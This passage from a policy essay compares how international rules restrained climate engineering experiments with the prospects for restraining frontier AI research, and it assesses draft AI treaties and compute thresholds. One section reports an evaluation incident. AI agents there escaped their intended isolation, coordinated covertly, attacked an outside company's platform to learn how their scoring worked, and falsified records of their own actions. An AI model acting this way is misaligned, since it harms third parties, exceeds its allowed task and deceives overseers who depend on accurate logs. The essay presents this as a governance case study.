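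The texts have been more useful to campaigners than to officials. Low and colleagues describe a standard argument that ETC Group and a few allied organisations now use against one experiment after another. The groups argue that the test leads towards full-scale use, may do local harm and lacks local consent. They also accuse the host government of breaking a UN moratorium, which puts the government's reputation at risk. They can cite the CBD's 2010 paragraph to support that accusation, whether or not it is binding.

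Campaigners can use the argument only if they notice a test. E-PEACE drew no campaign because its scientists did not call it geoengineering. Much the same happened with the Australian test, whose team described brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef as a way to protect coral from bleaching. The team complied with national environmental law and obtained the consent of the area's Indigenous custodian, and campaigners objected only after the first trial.

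The effect of the rules is also hard to isolate. According to Low and colleagues, the protests against Planktos both prompted the rules and created the network of organisations that later campaigned against SPICE and SCoPEx. Rules and cancellations would therefore tend to appear together even if the rules had no effect.

### Counts before and after the rules

Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues count 13 major iron experiments between 1993 and 2009 in *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials* (2026). Scientists have run none in the 17 years since, and the only large release in that time was the Haida company's in 2012. This is the sharpest drop in the record, and it came at about the right time for the rules to have caused it.

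The timing fits less well than it first appears to. Low and colleagues date about a dozen of the experiments to between 1993 and 2005, which leaves only LOHAFEX after that. The pause therefore began about two years before the London advisers' first statement. But scientists had been running only about one experiment a year, so a gap of two or three years could be chance.

There had been hardly any outdoor solar geoengineering tests, so their number did not fall. The earliest that Low and colleagues compare is the Russian test of 2008, when Yuri Izrael's team released sulphate particles from army vehicles at heights of 50 and 200 metres. A few cloud experiments followed, but neither SPICE nor SCoPEx flew.

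Desk research grew quickly in the same years. The first CBD decision and the London resolution, both from 2008, came in the middle of the surge in papers that followed Paul Crutzen's essay, and neither applied to computer models. We would expect this contrast if the rules held back outdoor work, but models are also cheaper than ships and don't draw protests.

Funding for solar geoengineering rose too. The Salata Institute's *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018* reports an increase from just over $1 million in 2008 to just over $8 million in 2018. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $19 million for 2011–2015 and $214 million for 2021–2025. Without the $75 million that investors put into Stardust, the later figure is still about seven times the earlier one.

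Critics of the field find the same trend. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) reports that spending rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025, and known payments from 16 to 100. The foundation found amounts for fewer than half of the payments it identified, and it thinks the true total is at least three or four times higher.

CBD membership does not predict which governments fund research. By SRM360's count, the United Kingdom, a party, has spent or committed $64 million, more than twice as much as the United States, which is not a party. China, also a party, has publicly reported less than $2 million. The United Kingdom, Australia and Germany are among the largest government funders and have also accepted the 2013 amendment, so they evidently see no conflict between funding research and supporting rules.

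No comparable count exists for commercial work at sea. In its October 2025 statement, IMO reported that Greenpeace and other observers had told the London parties of a "growing number" of marine activities, but gave no total. Most of the ventures that Low and colleagues describe use crushed rock or seaweed, not iron.

### Weighing the other explanations

The simplest explanation for the end of the iron experiments is that scientists had answered their first question, whether iron makes plankton grow. According to Buesseler and colleagues, finding out how much of the carbon absorbed by the plankton stays in the deep ocean would take a patch of about 1,000 square kilometres, three times the largest so far, watched for three to six months instead of the 10 to 40 days of earlier trials. Those trials had been limited by funding and by how long research ships could stay at sea. Anyone seeking money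 for a larger trial in 2010 would also have had to explain why LOHAFEX had stored so little carbon.

Lack of profit partly explains the absence of commercial iron fertilization. Climos, which had promised to follow the rules, closed in 2011 and blamed governments for failing to "maintain economic signals" that could support such projects. But companies have since returned to marine projects with other techniques, hoping to sell credits. Iron ought to attract them too, since Buesseler and colleagues cite an estimated cost of under 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, possibly among the lowest for any marine method. They also warn that the barrier to deployment is low "with or without good science".

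Even so, no company is known to have made a large iron release since 2012. The London resolution treats such a release as dumping if its purpose is to sell credits, and the parties adopted no comparable text on alkaline material until 2023. This difference between iron and alkalinity is the best evidence that an international rule has restrained anyone, but it is not conclusive, because the LOHAFEX result and the Haida affair had damaged iron's reputation with buyers. Some commercial plans also ended for unpublished reasons, including a trial off El Jadida in Morocco, announced in 2019, which Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean Fertilisation* lists as abandoned "for unknown reasons".

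Scientists avoided solar geoengineering before any rule covered it. When Izrael's team reported its test in 2009, researchers outside Russia quickly distanced themselves from it. Scientists' disapproval also affects funding, because government agencies seem to follow the IPCC and local climate scientists, according to AI Impacts. The University of Washington's cloud project, which later sprayed salt at Alameda, had been waiting since 2018, partly because it lacked money.

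Local opposition like that at Kiruna and Alameda can explain why a planned test fails, but not why scientists plan so few tests. The lack of an urgent need is probably a more important reason for that. For most of this period governments could still say that emissions cuts would keep warming within the Paris limits, so they had little reason to pay for an unpopular alternative.

Scientists' own reluctance and a shortage of money probably explain most of the scarcity of solar geoengineering tests. Local opposition then decided the outcome of the few tests that reached a launch site, and the CBD's text was one argument among several. Cost and a disappointing result seem to have limited scientific iron trials more than the rules did. The London resolution probably had more influence on commercial iron releases. These estimates are rough because the causes affect one another. A funder may hesitate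 because it expects protests, and the protesters may win support by quoting the CBD.

### Whether the rules favoured private firms

Some supporters of research make the opposite complaint, that the restrictions stopped small public studies and left the field to companies. Some of the evidence supports them. A company carried out the last large iron release, and Make Sunsets launched its balloons while Harvard could not fly an empty platform. Stardust's investors have supplied 28 per cent of the solar geoengineering funding that SRM360 has traced.

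The international rules caused little of this restraint. They were not what grounded Harvard's platform, and governments have not used the London rules to refuse a public iron trial on the high seas. Buesseler and colleagues hope to obtain the first permits for such a trial. The EPA has not yet applied the American dumping statute to a release there.

The rules may still have discouraged scientists from applying, partly through misunderstanding. Scientific American wrote that the London Protocol set an international ban on commercial iron fertilisation in 2013, but the amendment it refers to is not in force. A university that believed there was a ban might well advise its scientists to work on something else, and nobody can count the experiments dropped for this reason.

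The rules have shaped the site, funding and safeguards of the trial that Buesseler and colleagues now propose, without preventing it. They would add 10 to 50 tonnes of iron to the north-east Pacific. The Southern Ocean has more potential for storing carbon, but they think it premature to start there, partly because the Antarctic Treaty would require international consultation. They would meet the London test by refusing money from groups that want to sell carbon credits. They also plan to set limits beforehand for toxins, oxygen loss and other greenhouse gases, and to stop if the experiment approaches those limits.

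The claim that companies have taken over is also overstated. By SRM360's count, philanthropies and governments supplied about 71 per cent of solar geoengineering funding through 2025. The fear of private firms moving ahead of public science is better founded for ocean-based climate engineering, where Buesseler and colleagues warn that selling carbon credits before the science is ready would damage public trust in the field.

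### Signs that restraint is weakening

The summit in Reykjavik on 12 and 13 October 2026 was partly an attempt to make the field respectable. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a programme of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted about 250 participants from six continents. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists several foundations among the sponsors. Joshua Elliott, ARC's director, told Heatmap News that the world had "blown past every possible reasonable threshold" at which existing climate policy could lead to a safe and fair future. The UN's recent acknowledgement that warming will exceed 1.5°C has made that argument easier to make to donors.

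The organisers Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026), in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, want philanthropy to take the first risk by paying to turn laboratory ideas into "field-ready prototypes". Larger donors would follow, and governments would eventually supply the money and authority that deployment requires. The organisers describe this as giving society options in case it needs them. Their strategy comes from the field's own backers and describes the momentum towards use that opponents of small experiments fear.

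Even participants who favour research had doubts. Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati of DSG, which works on fair decision-making about solar geoengineering, reported "pressure from some actors to accelerate the field with fewer constraints" in *Big ambitions, bigger questions*. They also noted that people from the global South and climate-vulnerable communities made up a small share of those present.

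SRM360 counts 154 million dollars in funding already committed for 2026 onwards, about two-thirds of it from philanthropies. The United Kingdom provides 94 per cent of the government share. Some of the British money pays for work on governance. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), which ARIA funded, argues that a state without its own experts may negotiate from a weaker position even if it wants to prevent deployment. That gives governments opposed to the technology a reason to study it.

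Attitudes outside the field are changing as well. At a New York panel in September 2026, a leading scientist argued for treating solar geoengineering as a serious option (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly appear to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage. Iron research is reviving more cautiously. In September, Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026) announced common standards for field studies.

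Research grew in these years even though the international texts did not weaken. The CBD's parties used a stronger verb in 2024, and the London parties are seeking more ratifications. The growth suggests that the reluctance of scientists and funders had restrained research more than the texts had. So far the change has mainly been in funding and public discussion. Only about half of solar geoengineering funding to date has gone to research, mostly at universities, and no public programme has yet released particles into the stratosphere on the scale that SCoPEx planned.

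### What each instrument probably changed

| Instrument | Probable effect on research | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| London resolution (2008) and assessment framework (2010) | Discouraged companies from selling credits for iron releases, and shaped the next public iron trial | Moderate on the companies, high on the trial |
| CBD decisions (2008 and 2010) | Briefly halted LOHAFEX and gave campaigners an argument, but probably prevented no experiment on their own | High on the halt, moderate on the rest |
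| London Protocol amendment (2013) | Stopped no project, though some applicants already use its test | High |
| London Convention, through national dumping law | Led to a volume cap and monitoring for LOC-NESS | High |
| Failed UN Environment Assembly drafts (2019 and 2024) | No visible effect on experiments | High |
| Call for a non-use agreement (2022) | Did not stop total funding from rising, but may have kept some universities and funders away | Moderate on funding, low on universities |

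The judgement about companies and the London resolution is the most likely to change, because it rests on a single comparison between iron and alkalinity. If a company sold credits for an iron release and its government allowed it, the long gap since 2012 would look more like the result of a shortage of buyers. If the EPA permitted the north-east Pacific trial but refused a commercial rival permission to do the same thing at the same site, the evidence that the resolution restrained companies would be much stronger.

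## How frontier AI research differs from climate engineering research

Reluctant scientists and a shortage of money may have kept most climate engineering experiments from happening. In 2026, frontier AI researchers are worried but keep working, and money is abundant. Most of the other conditions that helped in the climate case are also weaker or missing, although AI is easier to control in one respect, because only a small number of companies are at the frontier.

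### What people have learned from older technologies

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) considers geoengineering alongside nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each case people held back from something that could have brought very large benefits. AI Impacts concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable regulation backs them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. Limits on use also slow development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper until regulation and protest reduced the number built, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

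The group lists several doubts about its own argument. It thinks the biggest is who could have captured the benefits, because an actor that cannot collect a benefit is not really tempted by it. The geoengineering taboo worked in a small research community, whereas AI already had a large literature and many people who had built careers on it. Norms about reactors work partly because anyone can recognise a reactor under construction, while a data centre training a new AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Finally, nuclear rules can tolerate an occasional failure, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

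Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments abandon such projects because the weapons that exist are better known than those that nobody built.

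Maas notes that investors in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The belief that the London Protocol already bans iron fertilisation is a similar mistake.

Maas does not expect the history to provide a blueprint. Restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to assemble, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI. Solar geoengineering has most of them. It needs a fleet of aircraft that nobody has built, it has no useful product before deployment, and many people find the idea repellent. That makes it one of the easier technologies to restrain, so success there would be little evidence that a harder one can be restrained.

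Other critics reject such comparisons, mostly in the debate about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and summarises the objections. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies do most AI research, and that people disagree about the danger of AI in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

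Hatz defends the comparison anyway. Even an analogy that supplies no template can give people concepts to think with, make ambitious proposals respectable, or warn them what will fail. On this view, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. But Hatz also notes that history cannot be rerun with one factor changed, and suspects that AI may develop faster than researchers can find the right precedent. The climate engineering record has the same limits, and is most useful as a source of warnings about drafting and a list of conditions that can be checked one by one.

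### Who gains, and how much they have already spent

A country that cooled the planet would share the cooling with everyone and could not charge for it. In its geoengineering case study, AI Impacts estimated that a large country might gain about $10 billion a year beyond what its existing climate policies achieve. Backlash would leave oil companies with little gain, and a threatened coastal city could build dykes for the same money or less.

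An AI company can charge its customers directly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Each generation of models brings in revenue that helps pay for the next, so developers can get a return before their research is finished. Stardust Solutions, the best-funded geoengineering company, has to persuade investors to wait for a government contract that may never come.

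Far more money goes into AI than into climate engineering research. SRM360 traced $214 million of funding for solar geoengineering from 2021 to 2025. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Alphabet up to $205 billion. At that rate, the two companies together would spend $214 million in under five hours. Not all of their spending is for AI, but even if only a tenth were, they would spend that much on AI in less than two days.

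This also undermines part of the 2023 argument. AI Impacts found its cases encouraging because the sums at stake were large compared with annual AI funding, which it put at around 100 billion dollars. Amazon and Alphabet alone now plan capital spending of about four times that, although capital spending is not quite the same as funding.

The money already committed to frontier AI makes a pause harder to agree on. When Harvard ended SCoPEx, a small team moved to another subject and kept its instrument. A long halt to frontier training would leave companies with data centres they could not use as intended, and they would lobby against it. They also have political access. Reuters reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to President Trump's political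 committee in 2025. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave 25 million dollars.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55 per cent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development, but such views are harder to act on in AI than in climate engineering. Opponents of climate engineering could act on theirs because every test needed a particular balloon base or pier. The nearest equivalent in AI is local opposition to data centres, but it is mostly about electricity demand and bills. A company that loses one site can also build elsewhere, and its research continues in the meantime.

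### Few companies, whose work is hard to see

AI compares best with climate engineering on the number of actors. Ten states might be able to build a fleet for aerosol injection, and perhaps two could use it against strong opposition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that governments could regulate frontier AI by watching five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the supply of advanced chips depend on one to three firms, while the goods covered by nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A government that controls the chips can therefore refuse them to a company that breaks the rules, whereas Make Sunsets could buy everything it needed for its balloons and launch them from a field.

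Belfield calculated that a frontier training run in 2030 might use five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, at a site nobody could hide. But the estimate assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power. Belfield warns that restraining AI research through computing power would be much less attractive if developers learned to spread training over many places or found much better algorithms. Work on algorithms is also part of frontier AI research, and it needs far less equipment than a full training run. A rule aimed at large data centres could therefore miss some of the research that makes them less necessary.

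People can see a data centre without knowing its purpose. Climate engineering has a similar problem, since an aerosol test and a deployment could use the same aircraft. But after a large aerosol release, other countries could measure the extra particles in the stratosphere, and the cooling would build up over years. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that a thief could copy without anyone outside the company knowing. Hatz notes that the nuclear field has no close equivalent to the release of such a file.

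### An evaluation that did damage before any release

The two-kilogram chalk test was harmless because it was far smaller than a deployment would be, but a test of a trained AI model uses the same software, with all its abilities, that the company may later sell. The test is safe only if it is contained, and containment failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using a computer. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, some running on an unreleased internal research model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, another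 safety group.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July they found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models, and roughly 700 agents took part. In their logged reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

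METR found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the evaluation scored its results, rather than to steal the answers. They were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not put in place. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Such falsification matters for any rule that relies on a developer's logs.

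The inquiry's three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

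A rule that applied only to model releases would not have prevented any of this. Nor would a rule that exempted safety research, since measuring dangerous abilities is a large part of that research. The London framework for ocean experiments fits better in one respect, because it makes applicants predict the effects of a test and plan for being wrong. OpenAI predicted that its agents would stay apart, but they began talking to each other within about a day of the start. The attack had already done its damage by the time it wound down on 12 July.

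The incident shows that the most capable models need control while they are still in the laboratory. Climate engineering rules never had to deal with that, because nobody can change the climate from a laboratory. The incident does not show that all AI research is dangerous. A student training a small model poses little risk, much like the team with the chalk, and the harm at Hugging Face was a computer break-in, not a catastrophe.

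### Researchers who worry, and rival states

Climate scientists mostly stayed away from geoengineering, whereas many AI researchers worry about their own field but continue the work. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, since neither the technology nor the institutions for doing so exist yet.

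The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They could slow their own companies, but they say they don't because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A norm of caution among geoengineers could work one scientist at a time, because a climate modeller who declined to fly a balloon lost nothing to a rival. But an AI researcher who resigns will probably be replaced, and the model will appear anyway.

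The signatories of the AI statement asked for a rule, whereas the climate taboo took the place of one. AI researchers may therefore be better allies for rule-makers than climate scientists were. If the heads of the companies want a common limit, a government does not have to fight the whole industry to get one. But signing a request is easy, and the signatories did not promise to accept any particular limit.

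Competition between states adds to the pressure. Cooling the planet benefits a country's rivals too, so a government loses little by waiting for someone else to go first, but most governments expect the leader in AI to gain economic and military advantages over the others. Some states may be starting to think about geoengineering in similar terms, as Lazard's 2026 report found, but in AI the expectation of national advantage is already shaping policy.

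Singapore's position shows how far this limits what governments think they can ask for. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN framework convention on AI safety. But he thought it was too late to ask for a safety pause while the United States and China were accelerating, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). He also had other reasons, and told an audience in New York, "I'm not a believer in putting a halt to AI development" (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). His government nevertheless regards loss of control over AI as "a very real risk". The African ministers who called for non-use of solar geoengineering faced no such race.

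Hatz describes how the United States proposed in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. A country that is behind in AI could object to a freeze on research for the same reason, even if it feared the technology as much as the leading country did.

### What international restraint exists in December 2026

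Governments have produced a good deal of text about AI since 2023. Very little of it limits research.

| Instrument | Legal force | Does it reach research before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (2024) | Binds the states that ratify it | Mostly no. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
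| Declarations of the AI summits, from Bletchley Park (2023) onwards | None | No. Governments recognised risks and promised to cooperate |
| Company commitments at the Seoul summit (2024) | Voluntary | Yes, on paper. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI (created 2025) | None | No. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion, and both leave out military AI |
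| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Partly. It covers companies' controls over their systems, but not which systems they may build |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but has no such requirement for research. The exception for harmful testing might cover an evaluation that led to a break-in, because a breach of private data can interfere with human rights. But a party can deal with private companies by means other than applying the convention's obligations to them directly. States may also exempt activities that protect their national security. The United States signed in 2024, but signature alone does not bind it.

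The summit texts are closer to the early CBD decisions, although they contain even less. At Bletchley Park the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which was an achievement, but they did not agree to stop or delay anything. The Seoul commitments went furthest toward restricting research, since a company that kept its word would have to halt development in some circumstances. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, so the promise is much like Stardust's rules for itself.

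President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the White House accord on 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. The administration was under growing scrutiny because OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had hacked other companies. According to The Straits Times, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company could break the second promise during an internal evaluation, before releasing anything, so the accord also applies to work inside the laboratory.

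The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord covers frontier AI research without slowing it. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes three layers of control: internal monitoring, external review and oversight by company boards. None is legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is between one government and companies, so no other state has a say in whether they keep it.

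A month later, Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting of leaders on frontier AI safety. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed there a trial of international incident reporting, so that other countries could learn from serious failures (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). If the trial covered incidents in testing, it would apply to research without restricting it. The CBD's parties tried to do roughly the same when they asked for reports on geoengineering, and five of them replied.

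### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The closest thing to a moratorium on AI research may be a request that no government has published. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

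In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they defended the research, arguing that it gives defenders time to act and that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

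Accounts differ on what the government wanted. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Two days later the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether any research stopped.

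If the reports are right, the request was aimed at research, unlike almost everything in the table. Rivalry was also a reason to pause, because officials feared that further work would produce something a competitor could steal. Governments normally fear that a pause will let a competitor catch up. The fear of theft applies to results that are dangerous to possess and easy to copy, and much less to general progress in AI, from which a government expects to benefit.

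A pause on one subject also has limited effect because laboratories found the weaknesses with general models, and anyone with sufficient access to a model that is good enough at mathematics can apply it to codebreaking. Models keep this ability even if cryptographers stop their work. The companies acknowledge this by restricting what their models will help with, but they remain free to train more capable ones.

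VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This rests on one journalist's reporting, but if accurate, it would be a stronger restraint on frontier AI than any international text. Its secrecy, however, makes it nearly useless to other governments, which cannot check a private request from an American intelligence agency or offer to match it. The CBD's paragraph on geoengineering is weak, but it is public, so a campaigner in Mexico or Sweden can quote it to an official.

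## Drafting an international rule on frontier AI research

No international agreement yet limits which AI models a company may build. Researchers have published draft agreements, and three are detailed enough to compare with the climate engineering record.

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They fear that superintelligence, AI able to outthink people at everything, could cause human extinction. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no approval. Article VIII also restricts research on four subjects: training methods that greatly raise a model's abilities or cut the computing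 power it needs, ways of spreading training over many unmonitored sites, better chip designs, and better chip manufacturing. A technical body would classify each kind of restricted work as prohibited or "controlled" (allowed under monitoring).

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits rather than a ban. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would examine a model at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause the work.

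In the third proposal, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that governments have capped training compute and asks when they should raise the cap. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap.

### What to restrain

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) did not define "small scale" with a number. An AI rule can use one, because developers can estimate a training run's compute before they start it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their proposed ban slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold, so the ban would cover much more than the frontier. Scher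 and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

A tonne of iron fertilises about as much plankton this year as last, but better algorithms and data have cut the compute needed to reach a given AI ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

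A drafter can lower the threshold every year or restrict the research that makes the threshold obsolete. Repeated lowering would eventually put ordinary computers under inspection, so Scher and colleagues added Article VIII, which restricts research. Climate engineering rules have had to restrict only releases into the sea or the air, not ideas.

### Forum and legal form

No forum for solar geoengineering combined American membership, the right remit and the power to make binding rules. An AI rule needs China as well. The draft treaty creates a new Executive Council around the United States and China that approves inspections, sets policy and can veto the technical staff. Other states could join the treaty, and the council could admit more members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly join as a state, so the draft suggests a side arrangement like the one under which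 Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections.

Under the AI draft, amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed, without ratification by anyone else, so two governments could change the treaty for everybody. By contrast, the London Protocol's amendment on marine geoengineering has been pending for 13 years because parties that don't respond are counted as refusing, and any party present can block a CBD decision.

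That speed gives the two governments a great deal of power. Article XII would let any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The targets could include states that never joined, and the council would review the action afterwards. Supporters of non-use argue that no institution can fairly control solar geoengineering unless the most vulnerable countries have a veto, which this treaty would not give them.

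Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but a weaker one against a treaty with a broader council. A drafter could let the two powers order inspections and tighten limits quickly, but require a vote of all parties to amend the treaty or authorise force. Requiring that vote would make the response to an emergency somewhat slower.

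Smaller states need a reason to accept such terms. Governments that accepted the London amendment received little except the duty to enforce it, but an AI agreement can offer access to the best chips, which only a few firms make. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would certify national regulation, and an agreement that uncertified countries could not import state-of-the-art chips.

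Experience with the London treaties suggests putting the prohibition in an article and the numerical threshold in an annex that parties can change quickly. The London Protocol lets a party opt out of an annex change. This did little harm for rules on sewage sludge, but it would defeat a compute limit because a rival would opt out first. In the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

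Some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues think treaties are out of reach for now and prefer voluntary standards. Soft law produced agreed texts on climate engineering within a year or two, and the London criteria still shape how scientists plan iron experiments. A promise to hold back an AI model is less useful, because each rival wants proof that the other has stopped. Soft law seems better suited to preparatory steps, such as agreeing on definitions and reporting incidents. Scher and colleagues suggest a staged route that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration.

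### The CBD sentence, rewritten for training runs

The CBD's 2010 moratorium, paragraph 8(w), is the obvious model for a quick text. Here is a version for AI that keeps its structure, with the draft treaty's number added:

> The parties invite governments to consider, according to national circumstances and priorities, preventing any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP that may endanger the public. The restriction would apply until a global control system exists, or until there is an adequate scientific basis for the run and governments have considered the risks. It would not apply to small-scale safety research that takes place in a controlled setting, serves a need for specific data, and has passed a thorough prior assessment.

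Suppose first that a company wants to train a general assistant with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The clause covers a run of that size, but it only requires the government to consider stopping it. The company can also deny that the model "may endanger the public" by pointing out that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A critic would answer that newer methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

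The exception makes matters worse. Experiments below the threshold need no exception, so "small-scale" is redundant unless it covers some experiments above the threshold. A run 10 per cent over would be the best candidate. If the company added a safety study to its project, the exception could permit a run that the threshold was meant to block.

Suppose a university team takes an existing model and sets it to break into a copy of a company's network, to measure how dangerous the model is. The team trains nothing, so the clause does not apply. Its requirements for a controlled setting and a prior assessment do not apply either, because they are part of the exception. For the same reason, the clause would not have applied to OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026, in which agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

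In the last case, three researchers invent a training method that needs only a third of the usual compute. They test it on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that the proposals use as a unit of measurement. At full speed, these chips take about 35 hours to perform 10²¹ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the limit, so the clause permits the work. Once the method is public, anyone can stay within the limit while building a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This in effect triples the limit without a vote by any government.

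| Project | Does the clause apply? | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, by the number | Whether the government must act, whether the model is dangerous, and whether the exception covers the run |
| Hacking test on an existing model | No | Nothing, so a dangerous test needs no safeguards |
| Method that cuts training compute by two thirds | No | Nothing, so the limit weakens without a decision |

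### Repairing the clause with an assessment

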